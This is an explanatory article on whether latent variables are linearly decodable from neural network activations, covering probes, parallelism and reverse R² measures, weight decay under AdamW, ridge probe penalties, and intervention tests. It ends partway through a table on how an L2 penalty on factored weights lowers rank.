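# How weight decay affects whether latent variables are linearly decodable from neural networks

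## What are a linearly decodable variable and weight decay?

Weight decay is a standard part of neural network training that shrinks each weight by a small fraction toward zero at every step. A latent variable is a quantity behind the data, such as the position of an object in an image or the sentiment of a sentence. It is linearly decodable if a linear map can predict it from the network's internal activations. Researchers test this by fitting such a map after training. The map often predicts the variable well, and nobody has settled why. Weight decay and similar pressures may push networks toward simple internal arrangements, or gradient descent alone, the data or the task may do so. A linear map might also succeed on almost any large enough collection of activations.

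### Probes and the linear representation hypothesis

A latent variable is a quantity that helps generate the data but that the network does not receive as an input. For example, if a program draws a ball at a random place and gives a network only the pixels, the ball's horizontal position is a latent variable. The representation of an input is the vector of activations that a chosen layer produces for it. A linear probe is a map Wr + b that predicts a variable from the representation r. After the network is trained, a researcher freezes it and fits W and b to make the prediction error small. If the error is also low on inputs not used for the fitting, the variable is linearly decodable from that layer.

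Whether a variable is linearly decodable depends on how it is defined. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. With the same network and board but different labels, probes distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy at the fourth of seven layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear decodability has a definite meaning only for a specified model, layer, variable and set of inputs.

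The linear representation hypothesis generalizes from such findings. In the version that *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) made popular, a network represents each feature of its input (any meaningful property, latent variables included) as a direction in the space of activations. The representation of an input is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes from its activations and weights, rely on this hypothesis in most of their tools. Probes read a feature from a direction, steering changes a network's behavior by adding a direction to its activations, and sparse autoencoders, which are small auxiliary networks, search for directions without labels. Elhage and colleagues argue that reverse engineering a network requires splitting its activations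 into parts that can be studied separately, and directions provide those parts. Chris Olah writes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that if representations did not add up in this way, it would be "back to the drawing board".

The hypothesis does not hold for all features. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists several counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Their main complaint is that the hypothesis is nearly impossible to refute if it is only claimed to hold for some features. They also point out that a successful probe shows that a layer contains the variable, but not whether later layers use it.

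### Two arrangements of four inputs

Suppose a network sees four images. An object stands on the right or on the left, and it is red or blue. Write position as p (+1 for right, −1 for left) and color as c (+1 for red, −1 for blue). The product p × c is the exclusive-or of the two: it is +1 for a red object on the right or a blue one on the left, and −1 otherwise. A layer might represent the four images in either of these ways:

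| Image | p | c | p × c | Square | Four orthogonal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, right | +1 | +1 | +1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| blue, right | +1 | −1 | −1 | (1, −1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| red, left | −1 | +1 | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| blue, left | −1 | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

In the square, a linear probe can decode position from the first coordinate and color from the second, but no linear probe can decode their exclusive-or. For any map w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + k, the outputs at each pair of opposite corners add up to 2k, whereas the exclusive-or requires a sum of +2 for one pair and −2 for the other.

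With four orthogonal vectors, every split is decodable because each image has its own coordinate and the probe can give each coordinate any weight. The weights (1, 1, −1, −1) decode position, (1, −1, 1, −1) decode color, and (1, −1, −1, 1) decode the exclusive-or.

So position and color pass the probe test in both arrangements, with zero error. The arrangements differ in how the representation shifts when one variable changes. In the square, moving an object from left to right shifts the representation by (2, 0), whether the object is red or blue. With orthogonal vectors, the shift is (1, 0, −1, 0) for a red object and (0, 1, 0, −1) for a blue one. These shifts are at right angles, so the direction that represents position depends on the object's color. This matters if a researcher fits a position probe only on the red images. In the square, the same probe also works on the blue images. With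 orthogonal vectors, the natural choice of weights is (1, 0, −1, 0), which gives 0 for both blue images, so the probe can't distinguish left from right.

The parallelism score puts a number on this. Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, define it for any number of binary variables y₁, y₂ and so on. Fix all variables except yₖ at some values α, and let r stand for the mean representation of the inputs with the given values. The shift that yₖ causes is

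Δₖ(α) = r(yₖ = +1, α) − r(yₖ = −1, α).

The score for yₖ is the cosine similarity between two such shifts, averaged over all pairs of different settings α and α′ of the other variables:

PSₖ = average of [ Δₖ(α) · Δₖ(α′) ] / [ ‖Δₖ(α)‖ ‖Δₖ(α′)‖ ].

Averaging over the variables gives a score for the whole representation, which is 1 for the square and 0 for the four orthogonal vectors. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) applied an earlier version of this score to recordings from monkeys. Their version takes the maximum over the possible ways of pairing up conditions, whereas Wang and colleagues average over fixed pairs, so numbers from the two papers are not directly comparable.

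Real networks can also make a variable linearly decodable without encoding it along a consistent direction. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four, and linear decoders on the last hidden layer could recover essentially all of them, with an average accuracy of 0.96. Probe accuracy alone therefore could not have shown which two variables the network had learned to report. Only those two had parallelism scores above chance, and only their decoders carried over to other digits when fitted on some of them. In the monkeys, too, a variable could be decodable with about 90% accuracy in one brain area while a decoder fitted under some conditions was at chance under the rest.

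The square and the orthogonal vectors are the ends of a range. We can move between them by giving the square a third coordinate equal to δ times the exclusive-or, so that the red object on the right becomes (1, 1, δ) and the blue one on the right becomes (1, −1, −δ). At δ = 0 the points form the flat square, and at δ = 1 they form a regular tetrahedron, the same shape as the four orthogonal vectors. In between, the parallelism score for position is (1 − δ²)/(1 + δ²). At δ = 0.1 the score is still 0.98, but every split of the points is already decodable, at least when there is no noise. For example, a probe can decode the exclusive-or by putting a weight of 10 on the third coordinate.

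Rank describes the same difference in terms of matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, which equals the number of its nonzero singular values (the factors by which it stretches its main directions). After we subtract each set's mean, the corners of the square span two directions and the four orthogonal vectors span three. If a layer's outputs come directly from a weight matrix of rank two, they lie in a plane and cannot bend out of it. Trained matrices seldom have exactly low rank, so researchers loosely call a matrix low-rank when a few of its singular values are much larger than the rest.

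### Decodable, parallel, dominant

"The network represents position linearly" can therefore mean that position is decodable (some probe predicts it), that position is also parallel (its direction stays the same when color and everything else change), or that the latent variables are dominant (they account for most of the representation's variance). Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, call a representation that meets the last condition a linear world model. They measure dominance by the reverse R², the share of the representation's variance that is a linear function of the latent variables.

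The claims rise in strength, but this ordering can fail when the latent variables account for only part of the variance. If they account for all of it, each must shift the representation by a fixed vector, so the directions are parallel. Parallel directions, however, do not imply that the latent variables account for most of the variance. Suppose we add to the square a coordinate equal to 10s, where s is an unrelated property that is +1 or −1, such as a light or dark background. Position and color keep exactly the same directions, but their share of the variance falls to 2 parts in 102. The ordering fails for the four orthogonal vectors, where position and color account for two thirds of the variance, the exclusive-or accounts for the remaining third, and the parallelism score is 0.

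Most of the evidence for the linear representation hypothesis comes from probes, which test decodability, but the additive form of the hypothesis requires parallel directions. Redescribing the features partly resolves this mismatch, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. The four orthogonal vectors are a perfectly linear representation of four features, "red on the right" and the three other combinations of color and position, but not of position and color as separate features.

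### Weight decay and the L2 penalty

In the form that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, trace to a 1988 paper by Hanson and Pratt, weight decay changes the ordinary training step in one place. Let θ stand for the weights, L for the loss, η for the learning rate and λ for the strength of the decay. Each step is then

θ ← (1 − λ)θ − η∇L(θ).

Without the factor (1 − λ), this is plain gradient descent. A more familiar way to keep weights small is the L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights, (λ′/2)‖θ‖², to the loss. The gradient of this term is λ′θ, so a plain gradient step subtracts an extra ηλ′θ from the weights. When λ′ = λ/η, the two methods take identical steps, so many papers and software libraries use their names interchangeably.

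The L2 penalty and weight decay have different effects under Adam, the optimizer that most large networks use in one version or another. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient (m̂) and one of its squared gradient (v̂), and moves the weight in proportion to m̂/√v̂. Weights with large and small gradients therefore move at similar speeds. If the L2 penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by √v̂ too. If two weights are equal in size, but one has gradients of typical magnitude 10 and the other 0.1, a penalty too weak to alter these figures shrinks the second weight a hundred times faster than the first. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that for any optimizer that rescales gradients unevenly, no choice of λ′ makes the L2 penalty equivalent to weight decay. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, a 2025 paper, says that the two also differ under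 gradient descent with momentum.

Their remedy, AdamW, takes the shrinking out of the gradient. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, write it as two updates:

θ′ = θ − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

θ_new = θ′ − ηλθ

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The first line uses only the gradients of the loss. The second shrinks every weight by the same fraction, ηλ, regardless of its gradients.

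Weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ per step, so the effect of λ depends on the learning rate η. Language-model developers commonly set λ = 0.1, which at a learning rate of 0.001 removes one ten-thousandth of each weight per step. Kutluozen and colleagues used λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.002 in a small simulation. Over its 2,000 steps, this decay shrinks any weight that receives no gradient to less than 2% of its initial value. However, Loshchilov and Hutter's own algorithm multiplies λ by a separate schedule factor instead of the learning rate.

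The distinction also affects which networks the theory covers. Wang and colleagues prove their results for networks at the exact minimum of a squared error plus an L2 penalty. Many experiments, including the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, use AdamW and stop after a set number of steps. These proofs give a reason to expect similar results under AdamW, but they don't establish them.

### Why a small penalty can matter

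Neural networks are overparameterized, meaning they have so many weights that a vast number of settings fit the same training data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) stresses overparameterization in contrasting neural networks with the models of classical learning theory. Weight decay's slight pull toward zero can therefore affect which of these settings training reaches, whereas it would hardly change the weights if the data determined them.

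Suppose a model computes β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ and must output 5 for the input (1, 2). Any weights on the line β₁ + 2β₂ = 5 fit perfectly, including (β₁, β₂) = (5, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). The loss is constant along this line, so only the penalty, however weak, favors one point on it over another. The sum of squared weights is smallest at (1, 2), and the minimum of loss plus penalty approaches that point as λ′ goes to zero. Weakening the penalty mostly slows movement along the line, which takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps. This delay figures in accounts of grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted the training data.

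Weight decay also favors some representations over others, because the network needs weights to compute its output from them. In the bent square, a network that must output the exclusive-or from a third coordinate of size δ = 0.1 needs a weight of 10 on that coordinate, which adds 100 to the sum of squares. Position needs a weight of only 1. Kutluozen and colleagues reason from this that weight decay should push the variables a task requires into the directions where the representation varies most. The penalty doesn't apply to their probes, since a researcher fits a probe after training and can let its weights grow as large as needed. Weight decay could therefore change how dominant a variable is while the variable remains perfectly decodable.

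Training without a penalty also favors particular solutions, a preference called the implicit bias of the training procedure. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) study this bias in diagonal linear networks in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. These networks are toy models in which products of weights make up each coefficient β. With large initial weights, training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which is (1, 2) in the example above. With small initial weights, it finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, (0, 2.5), which ignores one input.

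The two outcomes belong to two training regimes, lazy and rich. In lazy training, the weights and the representation barely change from their initial values, so learning amounts to fitting a linear map on fixed features. In rich training, the representation adapts to the task. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), initialization scale, learning rate and width together determine which regime a very wide network is in.

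Lazy and rich training can produce the two geometries of the four-image example. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) describes networks trained on an exclusive-or task with part of the input range held out. The lazy networks kept random, nearly orthogonal projections of their inputs and failed on the held-out part. The rich networks learned a low-dimensional arrangement, ignored irrelevant inputs, and generalized. The experimenters switched between the regimes by changing the size of the initial weights, so the difference does not depend on weight decay. But weight decay also shrinks the initial weights. After T steps of AdamW, only a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵀ of them remains, and the rest of the weights comes from the gradient updates.

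## What does a successful linear probe show?

A linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. If each of four images has its own coordinate, a probe can decode which group each image belongs to, however the images are grouped. A probe on a wide layer with random weights can do nearly the same for continuous variables such as position. Kutluozen and colleagues start from this fact and compare an untrained network with networks trained with and without weight decay. Their probes decode the latent variables almost perfectly from all three networks, but these variables account for very different shares of the variance in each.

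### Why random features are enough

A random feature is a function of the input with randomly drawn parameters, such as cos(w·x + b) with random w and b. One such feature carries little information about the variable a researcher wants to decode. But a linear probe computes a weighted sum of features, and a weighted sum of many random features can approximate any smooth function of the input.

*Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) turned this into a practical method. Kernel machines fit nonlinear functions by computing a similarity, the kernel, between pairs of training examples, which is slow on large datasets. Rahimi and Recht instead computed a few hundred random cosine features of each example, chosen so that the inner product of two examples' features approximates the kernel. A linear fit on these features then approximates the kernel machine. On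 a dataset of 32,000 examples, a linear fit on 500 random features had an error rate of 14.9% after 9 seconds of computing, compared with 15.1% after 7 minutes for an exact kernel machine.

A probe on a random layer is the same kind of linear fit. Kutluozen and colleagues calculate how wide the layer must be. Let ψ(x; ω) be a feature with random parameters ω, and suppose a latent variable z is an average of such features with coefficients β(ω):

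z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ(x; ω)].

A layer with d random features allows a probe to compute the sample version of this average:

ẑ(x) = (1/d) Σᵢ β(ωᵢ) ψ(x; ωᵢ).

The expected value of ẑ(x) is z(x), and the expected squared error of an average of d independent draws falls as 1/d. If no feature exceeds K in size and the mean of β² is at most B², the expected squared error is at most K²B²/d. For k latent variables, a probe with a total squared error below ε therefore exists with probability at least 1 − δ once

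d ≥ kK²B²/(εδ).

This argument holds even if the layer has learned nothing about z. However, the bound depends on B, which is larger the more abruptly z varies with the input. The bound also guarantees only that good probe weights exist, and a researcher still needs enough examples to find them.

Fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of a network shows how much of the probe's success comes from the network's training. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which studies a network that generates drug-like molecules, probes predicted drug-likeness with a score of 0.586 from the trained network and 0.581 from the untrained one. The scores were nearly equal even though only the trained network could generate good molecules. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well language models understand industrial machines, reports that probes decode the type of a machine fault as well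 from an untrained network as from the pretrained Qwen3-4B.

### Three tests beyond decoding

The usual score for a probe, here called forward R², is the share of the latent variables' variance that the probe predicts. Kutluozen and colleagues add three tests of the representation itself.

Reverse R² swaps the roles of the two sides. Instead of predicting the latent variables z from the representation r, it predicts r from z with the best linear map:

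reverse R² = 1 − E‖r − Wz − b‖² / E‖r − E[r]‖².

The idea comes from neuroscience. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) found that networks that predicted about half the variance in macaque neural responses often contained units that could not be predicted from those responses.

Forward R² can be 1 while reverse R² is arbitrarily close to 0. Suppose a representation contains k independent latent variables, each with variance 1, and M other coordinates, each with variance s², that are uncorrelated with them. A linear probe can recover the latent variables exactly, so forward R² is 1. Reverse R² is k/(k + s²M). With two latent variables and 98 other coordinates, all with variance 1, reverse R² is 0.02.

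A linear function of k latent variables can vary along at most k directions, so reverse R² cannot exceed the share of variance in the first k principal components (the orthogonal directions of greatest variance). Kutluozen and colleagues call this limit the ceiling and also report reverse R² as a fraction of it.

Spectral concentration measures whether the k leading components correspond to the latent variables z, regardless of how much variance those components carry. It is the average share of each component that is a linear function of z, after all k are rescaled to the same variance. A network can therefore have a spectral concentration of 1 even when much of its variance lies outside these components.

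The out-of-distribution test involves fitting a probe under some conditions and evaluating it under others, such as fitting the position probe on red images and evaluating it on blue ones. Of the three tests, only this one gives evidence about whether directions are parallel.

### Weight decay in a simulation

In the simulation, two latent variables are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. A frozen map turns them into 256 random cosines, which are the network's only input. The network has one hidden layer of rectified linear units and produces a representation of the same width. A linear readout is trained to output the two latent variables from this representation. Kutluozen and colleagues trained the network with AdamW for 2,000 steps, once without weight decay (λ = 0) and once with λ = 1, and compared both with an untrained copy. For the out-of-distribution test, they fitted the probe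 on points within 0.8 of the center and tested it on the rest.

At width 1024, the results were as follows:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Variance in the top two components | Out-of-distribution R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.892 |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 1.000 | 0.784 | 0.80 | 0.996 |
| Trained, λ = 1 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

Forward R² does not distinguish the three networks, and even the untrained one comes close to 1 at a width of about 100. Reverse R² separates them clearly. The untrained network's reverse R² of 0.2 does not indicate learning, because a linear function of the latent variables already explains 25% of the variance in its cosine inputs.

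Training pushed the two trained networks toward a forward R² of 1, because the loss was the error of a linear readout of these same two variables. The experiment therefore shows how weight decay affects the rest of the representation when a variable is decodable anyway. It cannot show that weight decay makes a variable decodable.

The trained networks score almost the same on the out-of-distribution test, at 0.996 and 1.000. Their spectral concentration is also similar, staying close to 1 for both at every width. So even without weight decay, the two leading directions are almost exactly the latent ones, but they carry only 80% of the variance. The remaining 20% lies in directions that the readout does not use. With λ = 1, that remainder nearly disappears.

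Kutluozen and colleagues attribute the effect to the weight decay penalty on the readout. Reading a variable from a direction with a tenth of the spread takes ten times the weight, which raises the penalty a hundredfold. This should push the variables that the readout depends on into high-variance directions.

This explanation fits the table only in part, because the latent variables already occupied the leading directions at λ = 0. The change was in the variance along other directions, which simple shrinkage could explain. Weights that feed directions the readout ignores receive no gradient from the loss, at least under plain gradient descent, so only weight decay acts on them. It shrinks them to less than 2% of their initial size by the end of the run, which reduces the variance they cause to less than a thousandth of its initial value. Kutluozen and colleagues applied weight decay to all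 weights at once, so their simulation cannot distinguish the two explanations, but a run with weight decay on the readout alone could.

The simulation is also limited to one task and two values of λ, one of which, λ = 1, is ten times the value common in language models. Wang and colleagues prove a related result for networks at the exact minimum of a penalized loss, but it concerns parallel directions rather than shares of variance.

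### Pretrained vision models

The pretrained vision models in the same paper did not resemble the λ = 1 network at any published setting of λ. Kutluozen and colleagues did not vary weight decay in these models, so the results show the outcome of ordinary training but not how weight decay affects it.

Their main test images, SVG-World, are computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. The latent variables are the twelve position coordinates of these figures. The same layouts come in two styles, underwater and Wild West. The table compares DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, with untrained copies of itself on these scenes, on photographs of faces (CelebA) and on three standard sets of simple objects. The first number in each cell is for the pretrained network and the second is for the untrained copies.

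| Images | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Reverse R² as a fraction of its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| CelebA | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

On SVG-World, a probe recovers the positions well from the pretrained network, although they account for less than a fifth of its variance. This share is about eight times their share in the untrained copy. Kutluozen and colleagues found the same pattern in the five other pretrained transformers they tested. Within the DINOv3 family, a probe decodes the positions better from the largest model than from the smallest (0.91 against 0.86), but they account for a smaller share of the largest model's variance (0.17 against 0.26), so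 a variable can be easier to decode even when it accounts for less of the variance.

Random features do not fully explain the linear probe's success at a width of 768. A probe on the untrained network can partially decode the people's positions but can hardly decode the small animals' positions. The bound on d predicts such a difference if a small object's position is a less smooth function of the pixels than a large object's.

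The directions are also partly stable across styles. When Kutluozen and colleagues fitted probes on one style and tested them on the other, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the pretrained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. But for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the untrained copy transferred almost as well as the pretrained one.

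On the sets of simple objects, reverse R² can be much higher for the untrained network than for the pretrained one, probably because position, size and color already dominate such images. On 3D Shapes, the raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84, so an untrained network that stays close to its input also scores highly. A high reverse R² therefore does not show that training made the chosen variables dominate a representation, although a low one rules out that they dominate it. The score also depends on which variables researchers include and how they encode them. On 3D Shapes, the difference in reverse R² (pretrained minus untrained) changes from −0.56 to +0.08 if the hues are encoded as plain numbers instead of points on a circle and the object's shape, otherwise left out, is included as a number.

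### The probe's own penalty

The untrained network's forward R² of 0.66 on SVG-World depends on how strongly the probe's weights are penalized. Kutluozen and colleagues first fitted all probes with the same fixed penalty, and the untrained network scored 0.33. Its score doubled when they chose the penalty by cross-validation, while the pretrained network's rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. The untrained networks' activations have 14 to 29 times less variance, and a fixed penalty constrains a probe more when the activations have low variance.

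Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out why. Their subject is the ridge probe, which minimizes its squared error plus ρ times the sum of its squared weights. (The letter ρ keeps this penalty apart from λ, which acts on the network during training.) Describe each activation by its coordinates along the principal components, and subtract the means. These coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset, so the weight on each can be found separately. For one component, let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j and fⱼ the value of the variable to decode. The probe minimizes

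Σⱼ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + ρw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σⱼ zⱼ² + ρ) = Σⱼ zⱼfⱼ. After division by the number of examples n, this becomes

w = cov(z, f) / (σ² + ρ/n),

where σ² is the variance along the component. Without a penalty, the weight is cov(z, f)/σ², and a small variance in the denominator can make it huge.

The covariance is almost never exactly zero, even for a component unrelated to the variable. In a sample of n examples, chance alone gives it a typical size of σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of f. The unpenalized weight is then about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks.

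For example, with 10,000 examples and σ_f = 1, a component with a standard deviation of 1 and a real covariance of 0.9 with the variable gets a weight of 0.9. Another component, with a standard deviation of 0.001 and only a chance covariance of 0.00001, gets a weight of 10. The probe's weight vector therefore points almost entirely along the irrelevant component. This barely affects the predictions, because that component contributes only 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 to them. With ρ = 100, the irrelevant component's weight drops to 0.001, while the real component's weight drops only to 0.89.

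As the ridge penalty ρ grows, the probe's weights become proportional to each component's covariance with the variable being decoded. A component unrelated to that variable therefore gets no weight, even if its variance is large.

The formula also matters when comparing networks, including language models, trained with different λ. If weight decay shrinks all activations to a third of their size, their variance falls to a ninth, and the same ρ has the effect of one nine times larger. Probe accuracy could then drop only because the activations are smaller. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling the activations or choosing ρ separately for each network.

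### Probe loss against intervention loss

Emneby and colleagues tested whether the network uses the directions that probes find. They changed the activations along a direction and compared the new output with the correct output for the variable's new value. The mean squared difference is the intervention loss.

The first test case was a small transformer trained to predict the output of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves among three hidden states and emits a token at each step. Predicting well requires tracking the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. These probabilities are latent variables whose correct values are known, and the correct output for any given probabilities is known too. In the second case, the language model Llama-2-7B completed sentences of the form "[name] was born in 19", and the latent variable was the person's birth year. The researchers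 copied the coordinate along the probe's direction from one person's activations into another's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match.

The comparison method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which selects directions by the results of such interventions, regardless of how well the latent variable can be decoded from them. The ridge penalties in the table gave the lowest intervention loss.

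| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-Markov transformer | no penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| | ridge, ρ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 |
| | ridge, ρ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

In both networks, the unpenalized probe decoded best, but intervening along its direction had almost no effect on the output. In Llama, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as the loss without intervention. The ridge probe decoded worse, but its intervention loss was close to that of DAS. In Llama, its direction was 26° from the DAS direction, compared with 85° for the unpenalized probe.

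Testing on new data reveals the problem in only one of the two cases. In Llama, the unpenalized probe's loss rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on held-out ones, so it had overfitted. In the hidden-Markov transformer, the unpenalized probe still outperformed the ridge probe about tenfold on held-out sequences. The main experiment there used every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, so sampling error cannot explain this advantage. Some low-variance directions had a small but real covariance with the latent variables, and dividing by σ² inflated it. Emneby and colleagues do not establish where that covariance comes from.

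The results support penalizing a probe, but they do not show that ridge regression reliably finds what a network uses. The researchers chose the penalty ρ by its intervention loss on one language model, where the best ridge probe removed only about half of that loss. The theory also covers continuous variables, whereas most probes are classifiers.

### Reading a variable and using it

A probe cannot show that later layers use a variable. Lee and colleagues therefore accept that a variable is used only if changing it in the representation produces the corresponding change in the output.

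Even with unlimited data, the best probe direction can differ from the direction in which the representation moves when the variable changes. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, r₁ = p + s and r₂ = s, where p is position and s is an unrelated disturbance. A probe with weights (1, −1) decodes position exactly, because subtracting r₂ from r₁ cancels the disturbance. But changing p changes only r₁, so the representation moves along (1, 0). A researcher who adds (1, −1) to the activations to change the position would also change s.

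This difference shows up in current language models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The range runs from a direction that fully corrects for such disturbances to the difference between the two classes' mean activations, and increasing the ridge penalty moves a probe along it. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering lay closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing did.

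Many directions also have little influence on what a network does next. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how strongly the output of four language models reacts to small changes in the activations. For a given text, the sensitivity was concentrated in roughly 25 to 50 directions out of several thousand. Restricting probes to such sensitive directions improved steering with the probes by 17–118%, while their accuracy at detecting concepts fell by only 3%. Because the restriction changed accuracy so little, accuracy alone is weak evidence that the network uses the direction a probe finds.

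A probe can decode a variable from activations that don't affect the network's output, and can do poorly on activations that do. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied vision transformers that count objects. In the last layer, probes decoded the count well from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at those positions changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them.

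### When an intervention misleads

The simplest intervention is ablation. A researcher removes the probe's direction from the activations and measures how much the network's accuracy drops. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the network may need the variable even if accuracy doesn't drop, because the variable usually remains in the activations after the ablation.

Suppose a layer holds two copies of a variable y, so that its activations are (y, y), and a probe reads the first. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy. If later layers use the second copy, the network's accuracy stays the same although the network depends on y. If they use the first, its accuracy drops sharply although y is still available. Jiang refitted probes after ablation in small sequence models and found this redundancy almost everywhere. In one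 network that tracked whether a string of bits had an odd or even number of ones, probe accuracy was 0.987 before ablation and 0.988 after ablation and refitting.

Jiang then removed up to 100 directions, one at a time, refitting the probe after each removal and stopping once it could barely decode the variable. On the parity task and one other, removing a single direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy. Removing the whole set eliminated 78–98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing equally many random directions eliminated at most 4%. The method only removes what a linear probe can decode, so the variable may still be encoded nonlinearly.

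Other parts of a network can also mask the effect of an ablation by appearing to compensate for it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components always counteract the ablated one, and that their response changes in proportion when its signal changes. In their account, the apparent compensation is this proportional change, not a repair triggered by the damage.

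An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a case with two orthogonal directions. The activation along the first differs by D between two inputs, but later layers ignore it. The activation along the second can affect the output, but it is the same for both inputs. Copying the coordinate along the diagonal between these directions from one input to the other shifts the activations by D/2 along each direction, and the shift along the second changes the output. The diagonal therefore appears to be the direction that the network uses for the variable, although neither component normally carries the variable to the output.

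Emneby and colleagues made the same kind of edit in Llama. They argue that they limited this risk by copying only values that the other person's activations really had. But the edit along the diagonal also copies a real value, and the unnatural shift appears only in its second part. A better reason for confidence is that they edited the residual stream, the running sum of all layers' outputs. Makelov and colleagues consider edits there less prone to the illusion than edits inside a layer.

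## How does weight decay lower the rank of a network's weights?

Weight decay cannot lower the rank of a matrix by itself. It multiplies every entry, and therefore every singular value, by the same factor just below one, so the number of nonzero singular values stays the same. Yet networks trained with weight decay often end up with weight matrices close to low rank. One explanation is that some weight matrices affect the network's output only through their product, and another is that stochastic gradient descent builds the weights from low-rank updates. Low rank matters for probes because the output of a rank-r matrix contains at most r independent linear functions of its input.

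### From squared weights to singular values

Suppose two weight matrices A and B affect a network's output only through their product W = AB, as in two linear layers with nothing between them. Many pairs give the same product, since we can double A and halve B. The loss is the same for all of them, but an L2 penalty favors the pair with the smallest weights. For single numbers with ab = s and s > 0,

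½(a² + b²) = s + ½(a − b)².

The smallest possible value is s, reached when a = b = √s. A squared penalty on the factors therefore penalizes their product in proportion to s rather than s².

For matrices, the singular values take the place of s. Let ‖A‖² be the sum of A's squared entries, and let the nuclear norm ‖W‖* be the sum of W's singular values. Write W = USVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and the diagonal matrix S holds the singular values. Then

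‖W‖* = tr(S) = tr(UᵀA · BV) ≤ ‖UᵀA‖ ‖BV‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because projecting a matrix onto orthonormal columns cannot increase its norm, and the third because (‖A‖ − ‖B‖)² is never negative. The pair A = U√S, B = √S Vᵀ makes all three equalities. So the smallest value of (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)/2 over all pairs with AB = W is the nuclear norm of W.

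To see the effect, suppose AB should match a target matrix with singular values 5, 2 and 0.3. The loss is half the squared error and the L2 penalty has strength λ′ = 0.5. The best product keeps the target's singular directions, so each singular value t can be found separately by minimizing

½(s − t)² + λ′t, with t ≥ 0.

The solution is t = s − λ′ if s > λ′, and t = 0 otherwise. For a single matrix W with the penalty (λ′/2)‖W‖², the solution is t = s/(1 + λ′).

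| | Singular values | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 5, 2, 0.3 | 3 |
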